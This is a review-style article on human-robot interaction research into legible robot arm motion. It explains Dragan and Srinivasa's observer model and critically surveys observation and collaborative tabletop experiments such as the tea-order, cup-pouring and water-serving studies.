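# User studies of legible robot behavior in collaborative tasks

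## What legible robot motion is and how studies measure its effects

Legible robot motion lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently while the robot is still moving. It is a topic in human-robot interaction, the branch of robotics that studies how people and robots work around each other. Legibility matters most when a person has to act on a guess about what the robot will do next.

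Suppose a robot and a person are filling tea orders together. The robot fetches either a blue cup or a green one, and the person fetches the ingredients that go with that colour, but the person doesn't know which cup comes next. The cups stand close together, so a hand moving straight for the blue cup also moves roughly towards the green one, and the person has to wait until late in the reach to be sure. If the hand swings out to the side of the blue cup away from the green one, the person can tell sooner and start on the ingredients while the robot is still reaching.

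Legible motion lets a person guess the robot's goal earlier, but the robot's hand travels further. Since the early 2010s, researchers have studied with human participants whether the earlier guess is worth the longer path, and whether legible motion changes anything else about working with a robot. The tea counter example comes from an experiment in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015).

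### Functional, predictable and legible motion

Most robot motion is functional motion, which is planned to reach the goal and avoid collisions without considering an observer. Dragan explains in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015) that the planners engineers commonly use for many-jointed arms search randomly for a collision-free path. The same reach can therefore differ on every run, sometimes with twists that no onlooker would expect, though this hardly matters when the robot works alone.

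Predictable motion is the motion an observer would expect if they knew the goal. For a reach across a table, this is normally the direct, efficient path. Experimenters usually compare legible motion with predictable motion, which is a much stricter test than comparing it with an erratic functional path.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that legibility and predictability are different properties and can even conflict, because they rest on inferences that run in opposite directions. Legible motion makes it easy to infer the goal from the motion, as when someone sees a man pour coffee beans into a grinder and concludes that he wants coffee. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects, as when someone who knows that the man wants coffee expects him to pour the beans. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in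 *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, borrow the distinction from psychological research on how people interpret actions, and they compare it to handwriting. People expect a friend's diary to be in an everyday scrawl, so the scrawl is predictable, but it is harder to read than the neat handwriting the friend uses for other readers.

How much the legible path differs from the direct one depends on the scene. When the cups are far apart, the direct path already reveals the goal early, so a different path would be little more legible. For the middle cup in a row of three, the direct path is the most legible, because a swing to either side would suggest a neighbouring cup. The legible path has to bend furthest from the direct one when the cups are close together.

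Motion from similar planners can have different labels in different studies. In the tea-order experiment, a random-search planner produced the functional motion. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), the motion labelled predictable came from a planner of the same family that yields short, efficient paths. That study also had an illegible condition, in which the robot first moved towards goals it did not intend to visit. A gain over illegible or functional motion is easier to get than a gain over predictable motion, so an effect is hard to interpret without knowing which motions the experimenters compared.

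*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion in Hallway Navigation* (2026) distinguishes goal legibility from passing-side legibility, meaning motion that shows early which side of a person the robot will pass on. For a robot on wheels, the passing side may be more useful to convey than the destination.

### A model of the observer

To plan a legible reach, a robot needs to estimate what someone would conclude after seeing only part of it. Dragan and Srinivasa's model assumes that people expect efficient motion. Each path has a cost C, which is higher for less efficient paths and in the simplest case is the path's length. The observer considers a path's probability to be proportional to exp(−C), so less efficient paths are still possible, but each increase of 1 in C makes a path about 2.7 times less likely.

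Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, then turns expectations about paths into beliefs about goals. In a slightly rearranged form, the result is:

P(G | ξ) = P(G) × exp( V(S,G) − C(ξ) − V(Q,G) ) ÷ Z

- ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the stretch of path seen so far, from the start S to the hand's current position Q.
- G is one of the candidate goals, and P(G | ξ) is the probability that the observer gives it after seeing ξ.
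- P(G) is the prior, the probability that the observer gave G before the robot moved.
- C(ξ) is the cost of the path so far.
- V(Q,G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from the current position to G, and V(S,G) is the lowest possible cost of getting there from the start.
- Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the candidate goals add up to one.

The exponent is the negative of the detour's extra cost, which is the cost of the motion so far, plus the minimum cost of reaching the goal from the robot's current position, minus the minimum cost of reaching it from the start. A goal is therefore improbable if the observed motion would be a long detour on the way to it.

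The formula is an approximation because it includes only the lowest-cost path from Q, while the observer should consider every path the robot could still take. The derivation assumes a quadratic cost. Dragan and Srinivasa also use length to explain the idea, but their worked examples use half the integral of squared velocity as the cost. The straight reach has the lowest cost under either measure.

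A legible path is one along which the right goal becomes probable early. The legibility score expresses this as a weighted average:

Legibility = ∫ P(R | ξ up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

R is the robot's real goal, t is the time since the motion began, and both integrals run from 0 to T, the duration of the motion. The weight f(t) sets how much each moment counts. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, which falls steadily to zero at the end, so the first half of the reach carries three quarters of the weight. They favor early moments because by the last moments any path has made the goal obvious, and a partner gains nothing by learning it then. A score of 1 would mean the observer was certain of the right goal from the first instant.

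In the two-cup example, suppose the cost is path length and the observer initially thinks both cups are equally likely to be the target. Each cup is 10 units from the hand's starting point, and the cups are 4 units apart. The table compares two ways the hand could start reaching for the blue cup, each observed at one moment partway through.

| | Nearly direct path | Bowed path |
|---|---|---|
| Length so far | 4 | 5.5 |
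| Distance left to the blue cup (the real goal) | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Distance left to the green cup | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Detour if the goal is blue | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Detour if the goal is green | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Model's probability for blue | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Length of the whole reach | 10.5 | 12 |

For the nearly direct path, the blue cup gets exp(−0.5), or 0.607, and the green cup gets exp(−1), or 0.368. Blue's share of the total is 0.62, not much better than an even chance. For the bowed path, blue gets exp(−2), or 0.135, and green gets exp(−4), or 0.018, so blue's share rises to 0.88. Everything except the remaining distances cancels, because the cups are equally far from the start and the length so far is the same whichever cup the robot is reaching for. Blue's share therefore depends only on how much nearer the hand is to blue than to green, which is half a unit on the first path and two units on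 the second. The bowed path is 12 units long instead of 10.5, about 14 percent longer.

The exact probabilities are only illustrative. They depend on the unit of length, because the derivation treats the strength of the observer's belief in efficiency as part of the cost. If every distance in the example were half as large, the model would give 0.56 and 0.73, and the bowed path would still have the higher probability.

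The table also shows the model's main weakness. On the bowed path, both explanations fit worse, since even if the goal is blue, the hand has made a detour of 2 units instead of 0.5. The model's confidence rises anyway, because it divides all belief between the two cups and leaves out the possibility that the robot is reaching for neither of them or has broken down. Following the model literally would therefore lead to ever wilder swings. Dragan and Srinivasa's *Generating Legible Motion* (2013) proves that in some two-goal scenes the planner can exaggerate without limit, and proposes a ceiling on the path's cost, called a trust region. Only tests with viewers can show where the ceiling belongs, and in the paper's tests, viewers' confidence did drop when the motion became too strange. The cost itself is another weakness, because people can have quite different ideas of how a given robot ought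 to move, and a path that is legible under one of those ideas may puzzle someone who holds another.

Researchers still use this model. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) bases its planner on the same observer and describes an extension in which the "goal" is a region to the left or right of an oncoming pedestrian. The methods for generating the motion have changed more. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) lists reinforcement learning, observer models trained on data, and diffusion, a technique that turns random noise into a trajectory step by step. A higher legibility score from any of these methods predicts that people will guess the robot's goal sooner, but it takes an experiment to find out whether they do.

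### What the experiments measure

The most direct measure is prediction time together with accuracy. Participants watch a video of a robot reaching for an object, stop it as soon as they feel sure of the goal, and name the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa combined time and accuracy into one score, which was zero for a wrong answer and higher for earlier right answers. They slowed the videos to 28 seconds so that differences in reaction time would matter little. As a result, the time saved in these videos doesn't equal the time a person would save working beside a robot.

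When the same researchers let people choose when to stop and guess, viewers of very exaggerated motion either answered almost at once or waited until the end, so the score missed a confusing stretch in the middle. A follow-up showed everyone the same first half and asked for a guess and a confidence rating. Dragan also points out that scoring a wrong answer as zero assumes the viewer would never change their mind, although everyone knows the goal by the end of the reach. Viewers also have nothing to do but guess, whereas someone busy sorting tea may look at the arm only occasionally.

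Coordination time applies the measure to a shared task. It runs from the start of the robot's motion until the person infers the right goal, by saying it or acting on it. In the tea-order experiment, participants had to call out the colour, and the clock stopped when they did so or when they began reaching for the right ingredients, whichever came first. This captures the moment when legible motion should help, but not what happens next. Some participants who had guessed correctly looked back at the robot to make sure, which used up part of the time they had gained. Asking for the colour aloud also makes guessing a separate task, which it seldom is at a real workbench.

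Total task time runs from the start of the robot's motion until the joint task is finished, so it includes the person's hesitation. It also depends on how fast the person's hands are and how long the robot takes, which can hide a small difference in guessing time. The way experimenters set the robot's speed matters a lot. Dragan and colleagues gave every reach the same duration to keep the comparison of guessing times fair. A longer path then takes no extra time because the robot's hand moves faster, by about 14 percent on average in the two-cup example. A robot that kept its speed constant would arrive later, and total task time could rise even while coordination time fell.

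Concurrent motion is the time, or share of the task, in which person and robot move at once. Whether more of it indicates better teamwork depends on the task. At the tea counter, the robot always needed longer than the person, so it was moving the whole time the person worked. Concurrent motion therefore equalled the time the person spent gathering ingredients and added no information. A slower participant would have scored higher, which could have been mistaken for better teamwork.

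Studies measure fluency, or how smoothly two partners mesh their actions, with both timing and questionnaires. *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Hoffman, 2019) set out the metrics that many later studies use. Four are timing measures: the person's idle time, the robot's idle time, concurrent activity, and functional delay, which is the gap between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's (negative if they overlap). On the questionnaire, people rate how much they agree with statements such as "The human-robot team worked fluently together."

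Timing measures of fluency agree only loosely with people's ratings. When Hoffman showed people simulated collaborations, ratings of fluency varied with the person's idle time and functional delay but not with the robot's idle time or concurrent activity. Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, repeated the test with videos of a real person and a real robot arm. About 50 people rated each set of three videos on eight statements, and for most statements the ratings did not change when the timing did. The clearest exception was the statement about the team working fluently, where agreement rose as concurrent activity increased from 28 to 49 percent of the task. The time when both partners stood idle shrank in the same videos, so it is unclear which change viewers were responding to.

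Both of those studies surveyed onlookers. In *Haptic Communication in Human-Human and Human-Robot Co-Manipulation* (2025), pairs moved an object together, and common objective measures such as task duration again showed no linear relation to rated fluency. It seems safest to treat team speed and perceived fluency as separate findings that each need their own evidence.

Trust and safety scales work like the fluency questionnaire. The tea-order experiment used three statements about trust, for example that the robot was trustworthy, and four about safety and comfort, including confidence that the arm would not hit the participant. Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha for such a scale, which measures how closely the answers to its statements correlate and has a maximum of 1. Here it was .91 for trust and .83 for safety and comfort. A high alpha does not show that people would give the same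 answers outside the laboratory, with no experimenter present. Participants were remarkably relaxed next to the erratic functional motion, and Dragan and colleagues suspected that the setting had led them to trust the robot too much.

Questionnaires can also blur the distinction between legibility and predictability that the research is about. Participants in the tea-order study rated the motion for both, and the two ratings correlated at .91. People seem to have decided that the motion that was easy to work with was also the one they had expected. Asking people afterward whether a robot moved predictably is therefore a poor substitute for asking them beforehand how they think it will move.

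A person who helps or corrects a robot needs to see its goal to judge whether to step in. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) uses legible motion to show users which goal the robot has inferred, so that they can hand over control once it has the right one. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) infer what a person wants from both the correction and when the person steps in.

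## Observation studies: how early people guess a robot arm's target

In an observation study, people watch a robot arm reach for something and say what they think it will pick up. They have no other task, so researchers can test whether legible motion helps people infer the goal before testing whether it helps them work.

With two objects and a clear view, people tend to guess the target earlier when the robot's hand swings away from the wrong object. But the gain is modest for a realistic robot arm and doesn't reliably appear when researchers add more objects or change the viewpoint. People also judge the target from the angle of the hand, the choice of grasp and the direction of the robot's head, none of which requires a longer path.

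### How the experiments work

Researchers put at least two objects within the arm's reach and prepare different motions towards one of them. A participant watches one of the motions, live or on video, until it stops partway, then guesses which object the arm is reaching for and sometimes rates their confidence.

The results depend partly on who stops the motion. If viewers stop it, the researchers learn when each person felt ready to answer, but a cautious viewer looks slower than a bold one who saw the same motion. If the researchers stop it, everyone sees the same amount, but accuracy is known only at the stopping points they chose. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, cut each reach at 25, 50 and 75 percent and showed every viewer the clips in that order, followed by the whole reach.

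In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths* (2016), Zhao, Shome and colleagues tracked people's guesses without stopping the motion. At Rutgers University, people sat in front of a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, and kept a swivelling pointer aimed at the cup they thought it was reaching for. A computer recorded the pointer throughout the eight-second reach. The response time was the last moment at which the pointer entered the right cup's zone, so an early correct guess didn't count if the viewer then abandoned it. However, people can follow the arm with the pointer instead of predicting where it will go. Zhao and colleagues suspected this for the cups near the middle, where the pointer often went past the target and had to come back.

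Researchers also have to keep viewers from knowing the target in advance. If every motion ends at the same object, someone who has seen one motion knows where the next will end, so each person can judge only one. Varying the target requires far fewer people, but they get better with practice during the session. Zhao and colleagues' 30 participants each watched 150 reaches to ten cups, in random order.

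Stopping a real arm mid-reach is awkward. In *Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024), 40 people watched Baxter robots that paused partway, and many found the sudden stops confusing. *Legible Shared Autonomy* interrupted simulated trials at the midpoint to ask questions, but dropped those questions when 15 people used a real arm, because stopping it would have disrupted the interaction and created a safety risk.

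### The 2013 comparison of legible and predictable motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) compared a legible and a predictable reach for each of three characters: a simulated dot, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, and a person whose head they cropped out to hide the gaze. Two objects stood close together, and the goal was always the one on the right. HERB's two videos had the same timing, elbow position and finger movements, so viewers could judge only by the path of the hand.

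For a study reported in their 2014 article, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 250 of them, judging by the reported degrees of freedom, did the guessing task. Each watched one video and stopped it when they knew the goal. The average score was 6.75 for legible motion and 5.73 for predictable motion (p = .019). Someone who stopped the video at a random moment and picked an object at random would average 2.5, which implies that a perfect score was 10. One point therefore corresponds to about a tenth of the reach.

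The standardized effect size was small, with the type of motion accounting for 2 percent of the variation in scores (η² = .02). One reason may be that the motions were similar. The observer model gave HERB's legible reach a legibility score of 0.67 and its predictable reach 0.63. Legible motion's advantage also looked weaker for the human character, whose viewers were usually right but answered later, although the differences between characters were not statistically significant. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people have such firm expectations of human movement that even a slightly odd reach lowers their confidence.

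The researchers think the main problem is finding out what each viewer expects. The rest of the participants knew the goal in advance, drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. For the dot and the person, they mostly drew straight lines. For HERB, the drawings were split between straight lines and bowed paths like the legible one, and people rated the direct reach as no more expected than the legible reach. The researchers then asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object and got five different answers. One thought the robot's hand was too big to go straight in without knocking over the other object, and another expected HERB to move one joint at a time.

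### How far exaggeration helps

In another 2013 experiment, reported in *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa tested how much a path should bend. They showed each of 297 people one video of a dot moving towards one of two goals. Each video used one of seven limits on the path's cost. The lowest limit allowed only the direct path, and the other six doubled from 10 to 320.

Scores rose until the ceiling reached 40 and then levelled off. All the paths with a ceiling of 20 or more scored higher than the direct one, and the amount of exaggeration accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in scores, ten times the share in the earlier experiment. The dot was probably an easy case because people expect it to go straight, as the observer model assumes, and it has no wrist or elbow to complicate its motion.

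Even at 320, the scores didn't drop significantly. The confusion showed up only in the follow-up, in which 90 more people watched the first half of the direct path, the path at 40 or the path at 320. On average, people were more often right and more confident at 40 than at either extreme. Those who saw the path at 320 were also much more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither goal. The paper gives p = 0.45 for the difference in confidence between 40 and 320, which must be a misprint, since the reported t(57) = 2.43 corresponds to a p of about 0.02.

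The ceiling of 40 doesn't transfer to a real arm, because it depends on the scene and on the units of cost. But with a real arm, too, exaggeration stops helping at some point and then starts to confuse people.

### More objects and other viewpoints

Exaggeration is harder to use in a row of objects, where a swing away from one can suggest another. Zhao and colleagues set out 15 cups, ten of which served as targets, and compared five types of path. People guessed the target fastest when the arm took a straight path with the hand pointing at the target. A curved, exaggerated path with the same pointing hand came second. They say this differs from the 2013 findings and attribute the difference to the number of targets. However, none of their pairwise tests found a significant difference between the straight and curved paths, so the results show no benefit from the curve but don't show that it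 did harm.

People took longest to guess the target when the robot used functional motion, the path that changes its joint angles as little as possible. This path is short only when measured in joint angles, and the hand often went past the cup and then returned.

Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues had participants watch a robot arm reach for targets among five objects in a row and among 20 objects in a clutter. Each time the arm paused, participants ranked up to five guesses. The researchers compared two planners, both designed for legibility. With either one, guesses were further from the right object in the cluttered scene, partly because 20 objects leave more ways to be wrong. The planners did about equally well with five objects, but with 20, a planner that steered the hand away from other objects did better than one that kept the hand high and then dropped it onto the target. Testing with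 only five objects would not have shown which planner to choose for the cluttered scene. The experiment had no predictable condition, so it doesn't show whether either planner would have beaten a direct reach. Many participants who disliked the sharp turns said they would have preferred straight lines.

The viewer's position also affects how well people guess the target. In a second experiment by Wallkotter and colleagues, 102 people watched the first half of two simulated reaches from one of three camera angles and chose among four cubes. The share who chose correctly changed with the angle, even though the motion was the same. A path that is clear from across the table may be unclear to someone standing beside the robot.

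Viewpoint may also help explain the worst result for exaggeration, reported in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* (Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues, 2018). Thirty people watched 96 videos of a simulated arm reaching for one of two cylinders. A correct answer scored the share of the video that had played by then, and a wrong answer scored 1, so lower scores were better. Ordinary reaches averaged 0.53 and reaches with an exaggerated swing averaged 0.63, so the swing made people slower, less accurate or both.

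Kebüde and colleagues suggest that a flat video from a single camera gave viewers a poor sense of depth, and that exaggeration needs to account for the observer's position. Familiarity with the ordinary reach may also have affected the results, because every viewer had watched 12 ordinary reaches and only six exaggerated ones before the test.

### Hand orientation, grasp and gaze

Two of Zhao and colleagues' five path types differed only in hand orientation. The hand travelled in the same straight line in both, but it pointed at the target in one and straight down in the other. In all three blocks of trials, people settled on the right cup significantly sooner when the hand pointed at it. There was no significant difference in how soon they got within two cups of the target. Pointing the hand seems to have helped people identify the exact cup more than the general area, without lengthening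 the hand's path.

Kebüde and colleagues looked for cues in the way people reach by asking 14 participants to reach for one of two bottles 5 centimetres apart. The experimenter pretended to work on a laptop in one condition and watched in the other, where participants had to make their choice as clear as possible through motion alone. When trying to be clear, they took longer to reach, 750 milliseconds on average instead of 650, and opened their hands widest earlier, at 59 percent of the reach instead of 71 percent. Many also changed their grasp, for instance by taking the nearer bottle from the front and the further one from above.

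Participants seldom swung wide when reaching, except in a few cases where one bottle partly blocked the other. The video could not show deviations of a centimetre or two, so smaller swings may have gone unnoticed. In the pilot, however, two people who already knew the research reached much as Dragan and colleagues' robots do. People may learn wide swings from the theory and seldom make them unprompted.

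The researchers then gave the simulated arm these cues in every combination. The table shows some of the average scores, on the same scale as before.

| Cues added to the reach | Share of the video before a right answer (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| Exaggerated swing | 0.63 |
| Earlier hand opening | 0.51 |
| Longer duration | 0.50 |
| Changed grasp | 0.52 |
| Exaggerated swing and changed grasp | 0.49 |
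| Longer duration and changed grasp | 0.46 |
| All four | 0.44 |

On its own, the swing made scores significantly worse than the plain reach did, while none of the other cues made a significant difference. The swing no longer made scores worse once the grasp changed too, and all four cues together gave the best score. Earlier hand opening had no detectable effect in the overall analysis either. Kebüde and colleagues think people may learn from it that the arm is about to grasp something, but not which object.

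The evidence for these differences is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. A slower reach lasts longer, so the time a viewer needs to press a key is a smaller share of it, and the score improves even if the viewer doesn't recognize the target any sooner. The statistical tests also treated 2,880 guesses from only 30 people as independent, which makes the p-values too small.

According to Kebüde and colleagues, *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion* (Bodden, Rakita and colleagues, 2016) found that simple or straight motion can be as expressive as legible motion, depending on how much the robot resembles a person. People might see a curved motion as purposeful on a human-like arm but as a mechanical quirk on another.

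A robot with a head can also signal its target by turning its head. Lúčny, Antonj and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the legibility of humanoid robot arm movements in a pointing task*, tested 28 people with NICO, a humanoid robot. NICO turned its head towards a spot on a touchscreen, moved its arm towards the spot, or did both. The arm stopped 60 or 80 percent of the way there. Participants then heard a beep and touched the place where they thought the movement would have ended.

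People were most accurate when the head and arm pointed to the same spot, whether the motion stopped at 60 or 80 percent. The head alone led to smaller errors than the arm alone at 60 percent, but larger ones at 80 percent. People tended to place the target too far to the side when the arm moved, but not when they saw the head alone. They also responded fastest to the head alone, which practice can't explain because those trials always came first.

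The average error fell from 121 millimetres at the 60 percent stopping point to 85 at the 80 percent one. Everyone did the 60 percent trials first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The arm followed the same straight path in both cases, so the result shows at most that people guess better after seeing more of a reach. Lúčny and colleagues also ran trials in which NICO looked slightly away from the spot it was pointing to. These could have shown whether people trust gaze or pointing more, but the team reported no results for them.

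### How well legibility formulas predict people's guesses

Researchers usually test a planner with the paths it produces. Wallkotter and colleagues instead designed eight reaches by hand, including one intended to mislead, and filmed a real robot arm performing them in front of three objects. They recruited 640 people online, about 80 for each reach, and calculated the share who named the right object after each clip. They also checked whether ten legibility formulas from six earlier papers ranked the clips in the same order as people's accuracy did.

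The rank correlations were around .5 in size, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The highest was for a formula that uses people's guesses as an input, so it is weak evidence that the formula works. Several formulas had negative correlations because they penalize long paths. Clips that show more of the reach contain longer paths and are easier to guess from, so these formulas gave low scores to the clips that people found clearest. Differences in how much of the reach the clips show may also have inflated the correlations for other formulas, since any score that rises as the hand nears its goal will agree with people to some extent.

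Viewers' accuracy didn't always rise steadily during a reach. For one reach, fewer viewers guessed the target correctly halfway through than a quarter of the way through. A motion can therefore be clear early and then briefly become confusing, which a single average over the whole reach would hide.

Dragan and Srinivasa's formula did about as well as most of the others on these eight reaches. In the experiment with three camera angles, it wrongly rated the straighter of the two reaches as more legible. One mistake on a single pair is too little to reject the formula, but it is a reason for caution about planners that researchers have tested only against a formula. A high score on the 2013 formula, which *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) also uses, is at best moderate evidence that people will guess the target sooner.

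### From watching to working

Observation studies isolate the effect of motion well because researchers can keep the target, the duration and the rest of the robot's behaviour the same. Online videos also let them recruit enough people to detect small differences. If viewers with nothing else to do can't tell the target from a motion, a busy coworker probably can't either. But a motion that is clear to viewers may still be unclear to a coworker, because viewers have several advantages that a coworker lacks.

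Observers can give the robot their undivided attention, which lets them catch the arm's early swing. Busy people may benefit more from legible motion, though. In their pilot, Zhao and colleagues collected guesses through a web page, which took more mental effort than the pointer, and the gap between the best and worst paths was larger. The pilot's reaches also varied in duration, so the extra effort may not be the cause. The hallway study *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* varied distraction directly and found that it changes the effects of legible motion.

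Viewers also choose from a short list. With two objects, a blind guess is right half the time, and a slight lean to one side can be enough to identify the target. Lúčny and colleagues' participants saw no marked targets, and after 60 percent of the reach their guesses were off by 12 centimetres on average. The two boxes in the real-arm test of *Legible Shared Autonomy* were only 8 centimetres apart. The robots and tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that much of the precision in these studies may come from knowing the options in advance.

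Online viewers also lose nothing if they stop the video too soon and guess wrong, whereas a coworker who fetches the wrong part has to put it back. People at work may therefore wait until they are surer. Even a correct early guess may not change what they do. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* notes that earlier research had largely not explored how legible motion affects the feedback people give robots.

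The 2013 gain of about a tenth of a reach would be only about 0.3 seconds on a three-second reach. To benefit, a coworker would have to notice the motion, trust the guess and start on something useful within that time. Dragan and colleagues tested this in the tea-order experiment, where participants had their own work to do.

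## Tabletop experiments: working beside a robot arm

In the tea-order experiment, people identified the robot's target cup about a third sooner when its arm moved legibly than when it moved predictably, but they didn't finish gathering their ingredients significantly sooner. Two later experiments with other tasks found no clear improvement in how quickly people guessed. Robots that learned their motion from people's reaction times made people faster, although part of that improvement came from practice.

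### The tea-order experiment

Dragan and colleagues recruited 18 people aged 18 to 61, only five of whom had a technical background. Each worked with a two-armed mobile robot to fill four tea orders in a row. For each order, the robot fetched one of four coloured cups while the participant took the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins, and both put their items on a tray.

Participants knew that the robot would take the two front cups first and then the two at the back. They had to guess only on the first and third orders, because on the second and fourth there was just one cup left in the row. The front cups stood far enough apart for a direct reach to reveal the target early. The back cups were closer together and further from the robot, which made a direct reach ambiguous. The main results come from the third order.

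Everyone filled the four orders three times, once each with functional, predictable and legible motion, and the researchers used every possible sequence of the three equally often. They described the motions only as three "programs", so that people wouldn't look for differences in how the arm moved. Each participant first did a practice round with predictable motion and a different order of cups. This led people to expect a direct reach, so any bias from the practice should have favored predictable motion.

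The functional motion was close to a worst case. The researchers generated several random-search paths for each reach and used the least legible one. The large differences between functional motion and the other two types of motion therefore don't show how an average functional path would have performed.

On the ambiguous order, coordination time was 33 percent shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion. Coordination took longer with functional motion than with predictable motion, and this difference was larger (p < .0001). On the unambiguous first order, legible and predictable motion did equally well, as the observer model implies.

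Total task time, however, did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion (p = .27). Dragan and colleagues measured it until the participant's last ingredient touched the tray. Fifteen of the 18 participants finished sooner with legible motion, so the test may have missed a small saving. But people took slightly longer to gather the ingredients after legible motion, because some of those who had guessed early looked back at the robot to check, which someone who waits until the arm has almost arrived has less reason to do.

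During functional motion, a few people leaned back or took a curved route to the tray, but participants complained more about being unable to keep up than about safety. One participant called out "Wait for me!" as she hurried to catch up. Others read intentions into the random path and said the robot was searching for a cup or had tricked them. One person preferred the functional program, and a couple rated it the most intelligent.

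At the end, 12 of the 18 participants preferred legible motion. A score combining this preference with their choices of the easiest program and the one they were fastest with was also higher for legible than for predictable motion (p < .01). Legible motion tended to get higher ratings too, with the largest gap in fluency and none in safety, but no difference from predictable motion was significant. The ratings may have been too close to the top of the scale to show a difference. When asked whether it was easy to predict the robot's target, participants gave predictable motion an average of 6 out of 7 and legible motion 6.61.

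Introverted participants were more likely to prefer legible motion (r = −.49 between extroversion and preference), but extroversion was unrelated to how much legible motion helped participants guess. The study tested several personality traits on 18 people, so the link with preference could easily be chance.

### Why legible motion seemed like the expected motion

Dragan and colleagues predicted that people would rate legible motion as clearer and predictable motion as closer to what they expected. Participants instead tended to rate legible motion higher on both. Some called the legible path "direct" or "efficient", although it was longer. Some remembered the predictable path as inefficient, or as heading for the wrong cup at first, although it had not.

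The researchers call this rationalization, and they suspect that it happens because the task depends on inferring the robot's goal.

To test the idea, they ran an online follow-up with 16 people who had no goal to infer. Participants watched a motion from the practice round and thought about how the robot would reach in the ambiguous scene. They then watched a video of each motion and chose the one that better matched their expectation. Participants chose the predictable motion about 70 percent of the time (p = .0251). That p-value matches a one-sided test on 22 of 32 choices, so each person probably chose twice. If each person had chosen only once, a split of 11 out of 16 would not have been significant.

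The follow-up supports the rationalization account, but it differed from the first study in several ways. Its 16 participants were new, they watched videos instead of standing beside the robot, and they pictured the motion before they saw it. Picturing it first may alone explain the difference in results, because someone who has just imagined a direct reach has a specific motion to compare the video with. In a cleaner test, everyone would stand beside the same robot, only half would have a reason to guess its goal, and all would answer the same question.

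Whatever the cause, participants at the tea counter did not mind the robot's longer path. Several noticed that it moved widely to one side and described this as helpful.

### Pouring and serving

Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a robot arm that moved legibly and also tried to infer the person's intentions. Eighteen university students worked with the arm to empty cups into bins. In each round, the student picked up a cup from the left or right side of the table, and the robot had to infer which side and take a cup from the other. The robot then emptied its cup into one of two bins, and the student had to infer which bin and pour into the same one.

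The experiment crossed two types of motion with two ways of recognizing the student's choice, which made four conditions of four rounds each. The arm moved to the bin either predictably, in a straight line, or legibly, along a path generated by Dragan and Srinivasa's planner. With intent recognition, the robot tracked a blue glove on the student's hand and identified the chosen cup before the student grasped it. Without intent recognition, the robot waited until a cup had left the table. Chang and colleagues left out the rounds in which recognition failed, so their results apply only when the system works.

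The researchers measured the time between the arm setting off for the bin and the student starting to move a cup towards the bin they had predicted. The type of motion had only a marginal effect on this time (p < .09) and no significant effect on how long students then took to start pouring. But the measure may have missed a real difference in how early students guessed the bin, because many of them timed their pouring to coincide with the robot's instead of trying to finish quickly. A student who knew the right bin early but waited in order to pour in step with the robot would have looked slow to guess.

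Because of this, the researchers paid particular attention to concurrent motion. Its share of the task depended on the combination of motion type and recognition timing (p < .01). Legible motion led to more concurrent motion than predictable motion when the robot recognized the student's choice late, but less when it recognized the choice early. Chang and colleagues suggest that students joined in most easily when the robot was consistently quick or consistently slow. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

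The students' opinions were clearer than their timing. They rated legible motion significantly higher for fluency, the robot's contribution and capability, and legibility. Fourteen of the 18 thought one program stood out. Seven of them chose legible motion with intent recognition, and four chose legible motion without it. Intent recognition alone had no significant effect on any of these ratings. The paper attributes better team performance to the combined system, but the evidence for this is mostly the students' opinions of the system.

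A robot may also have to make its goal clear to several people at once. Faria, Silva and colleagues (2017), in *Me and You Together*, had a Baxter robot pour water for 33 people in groups of three. Everyone held a cup, and the robot chose at random whom to serve next. People cooperated with the movement if they thought the robot was coming to them, and moved their cups slightly away if they thought it wasn't.

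The researchers guided the robot's arm by hand to teach it direct, predictable movements and wide, legible ones. They also tested a hybrid, in which the robot chose between the two based on where the cups were. It moved directly when other cups closely surrounded the target or stood on the side from which the arm would approach. It swung wide when the other cups were all on one side and it could approach from the free side.

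| | Predictable | Legible | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to realize that the robot was serving oneself | 2.63 s | 3.00 s | 1.70 s |
| Median time to realize that it was serving someone else | 2.66 s | 1.59 s | 1.11 s |
| Movements that two people misread | 6 of 33 | 1 of 33 | 0 of 33 |

Hybrid motion was significantly faster than both legible and predictable motion on both measures of time. Legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion for the person being served. It seemed to help the other two people realize sooner that the robot wasn't coming to them, but that difference was not significant either. Faria and colleagues report p = .77, which looks like a misprint because their test statistic (Z = −1.778) corresponds to about .075. The differences in misreadings were not significant.

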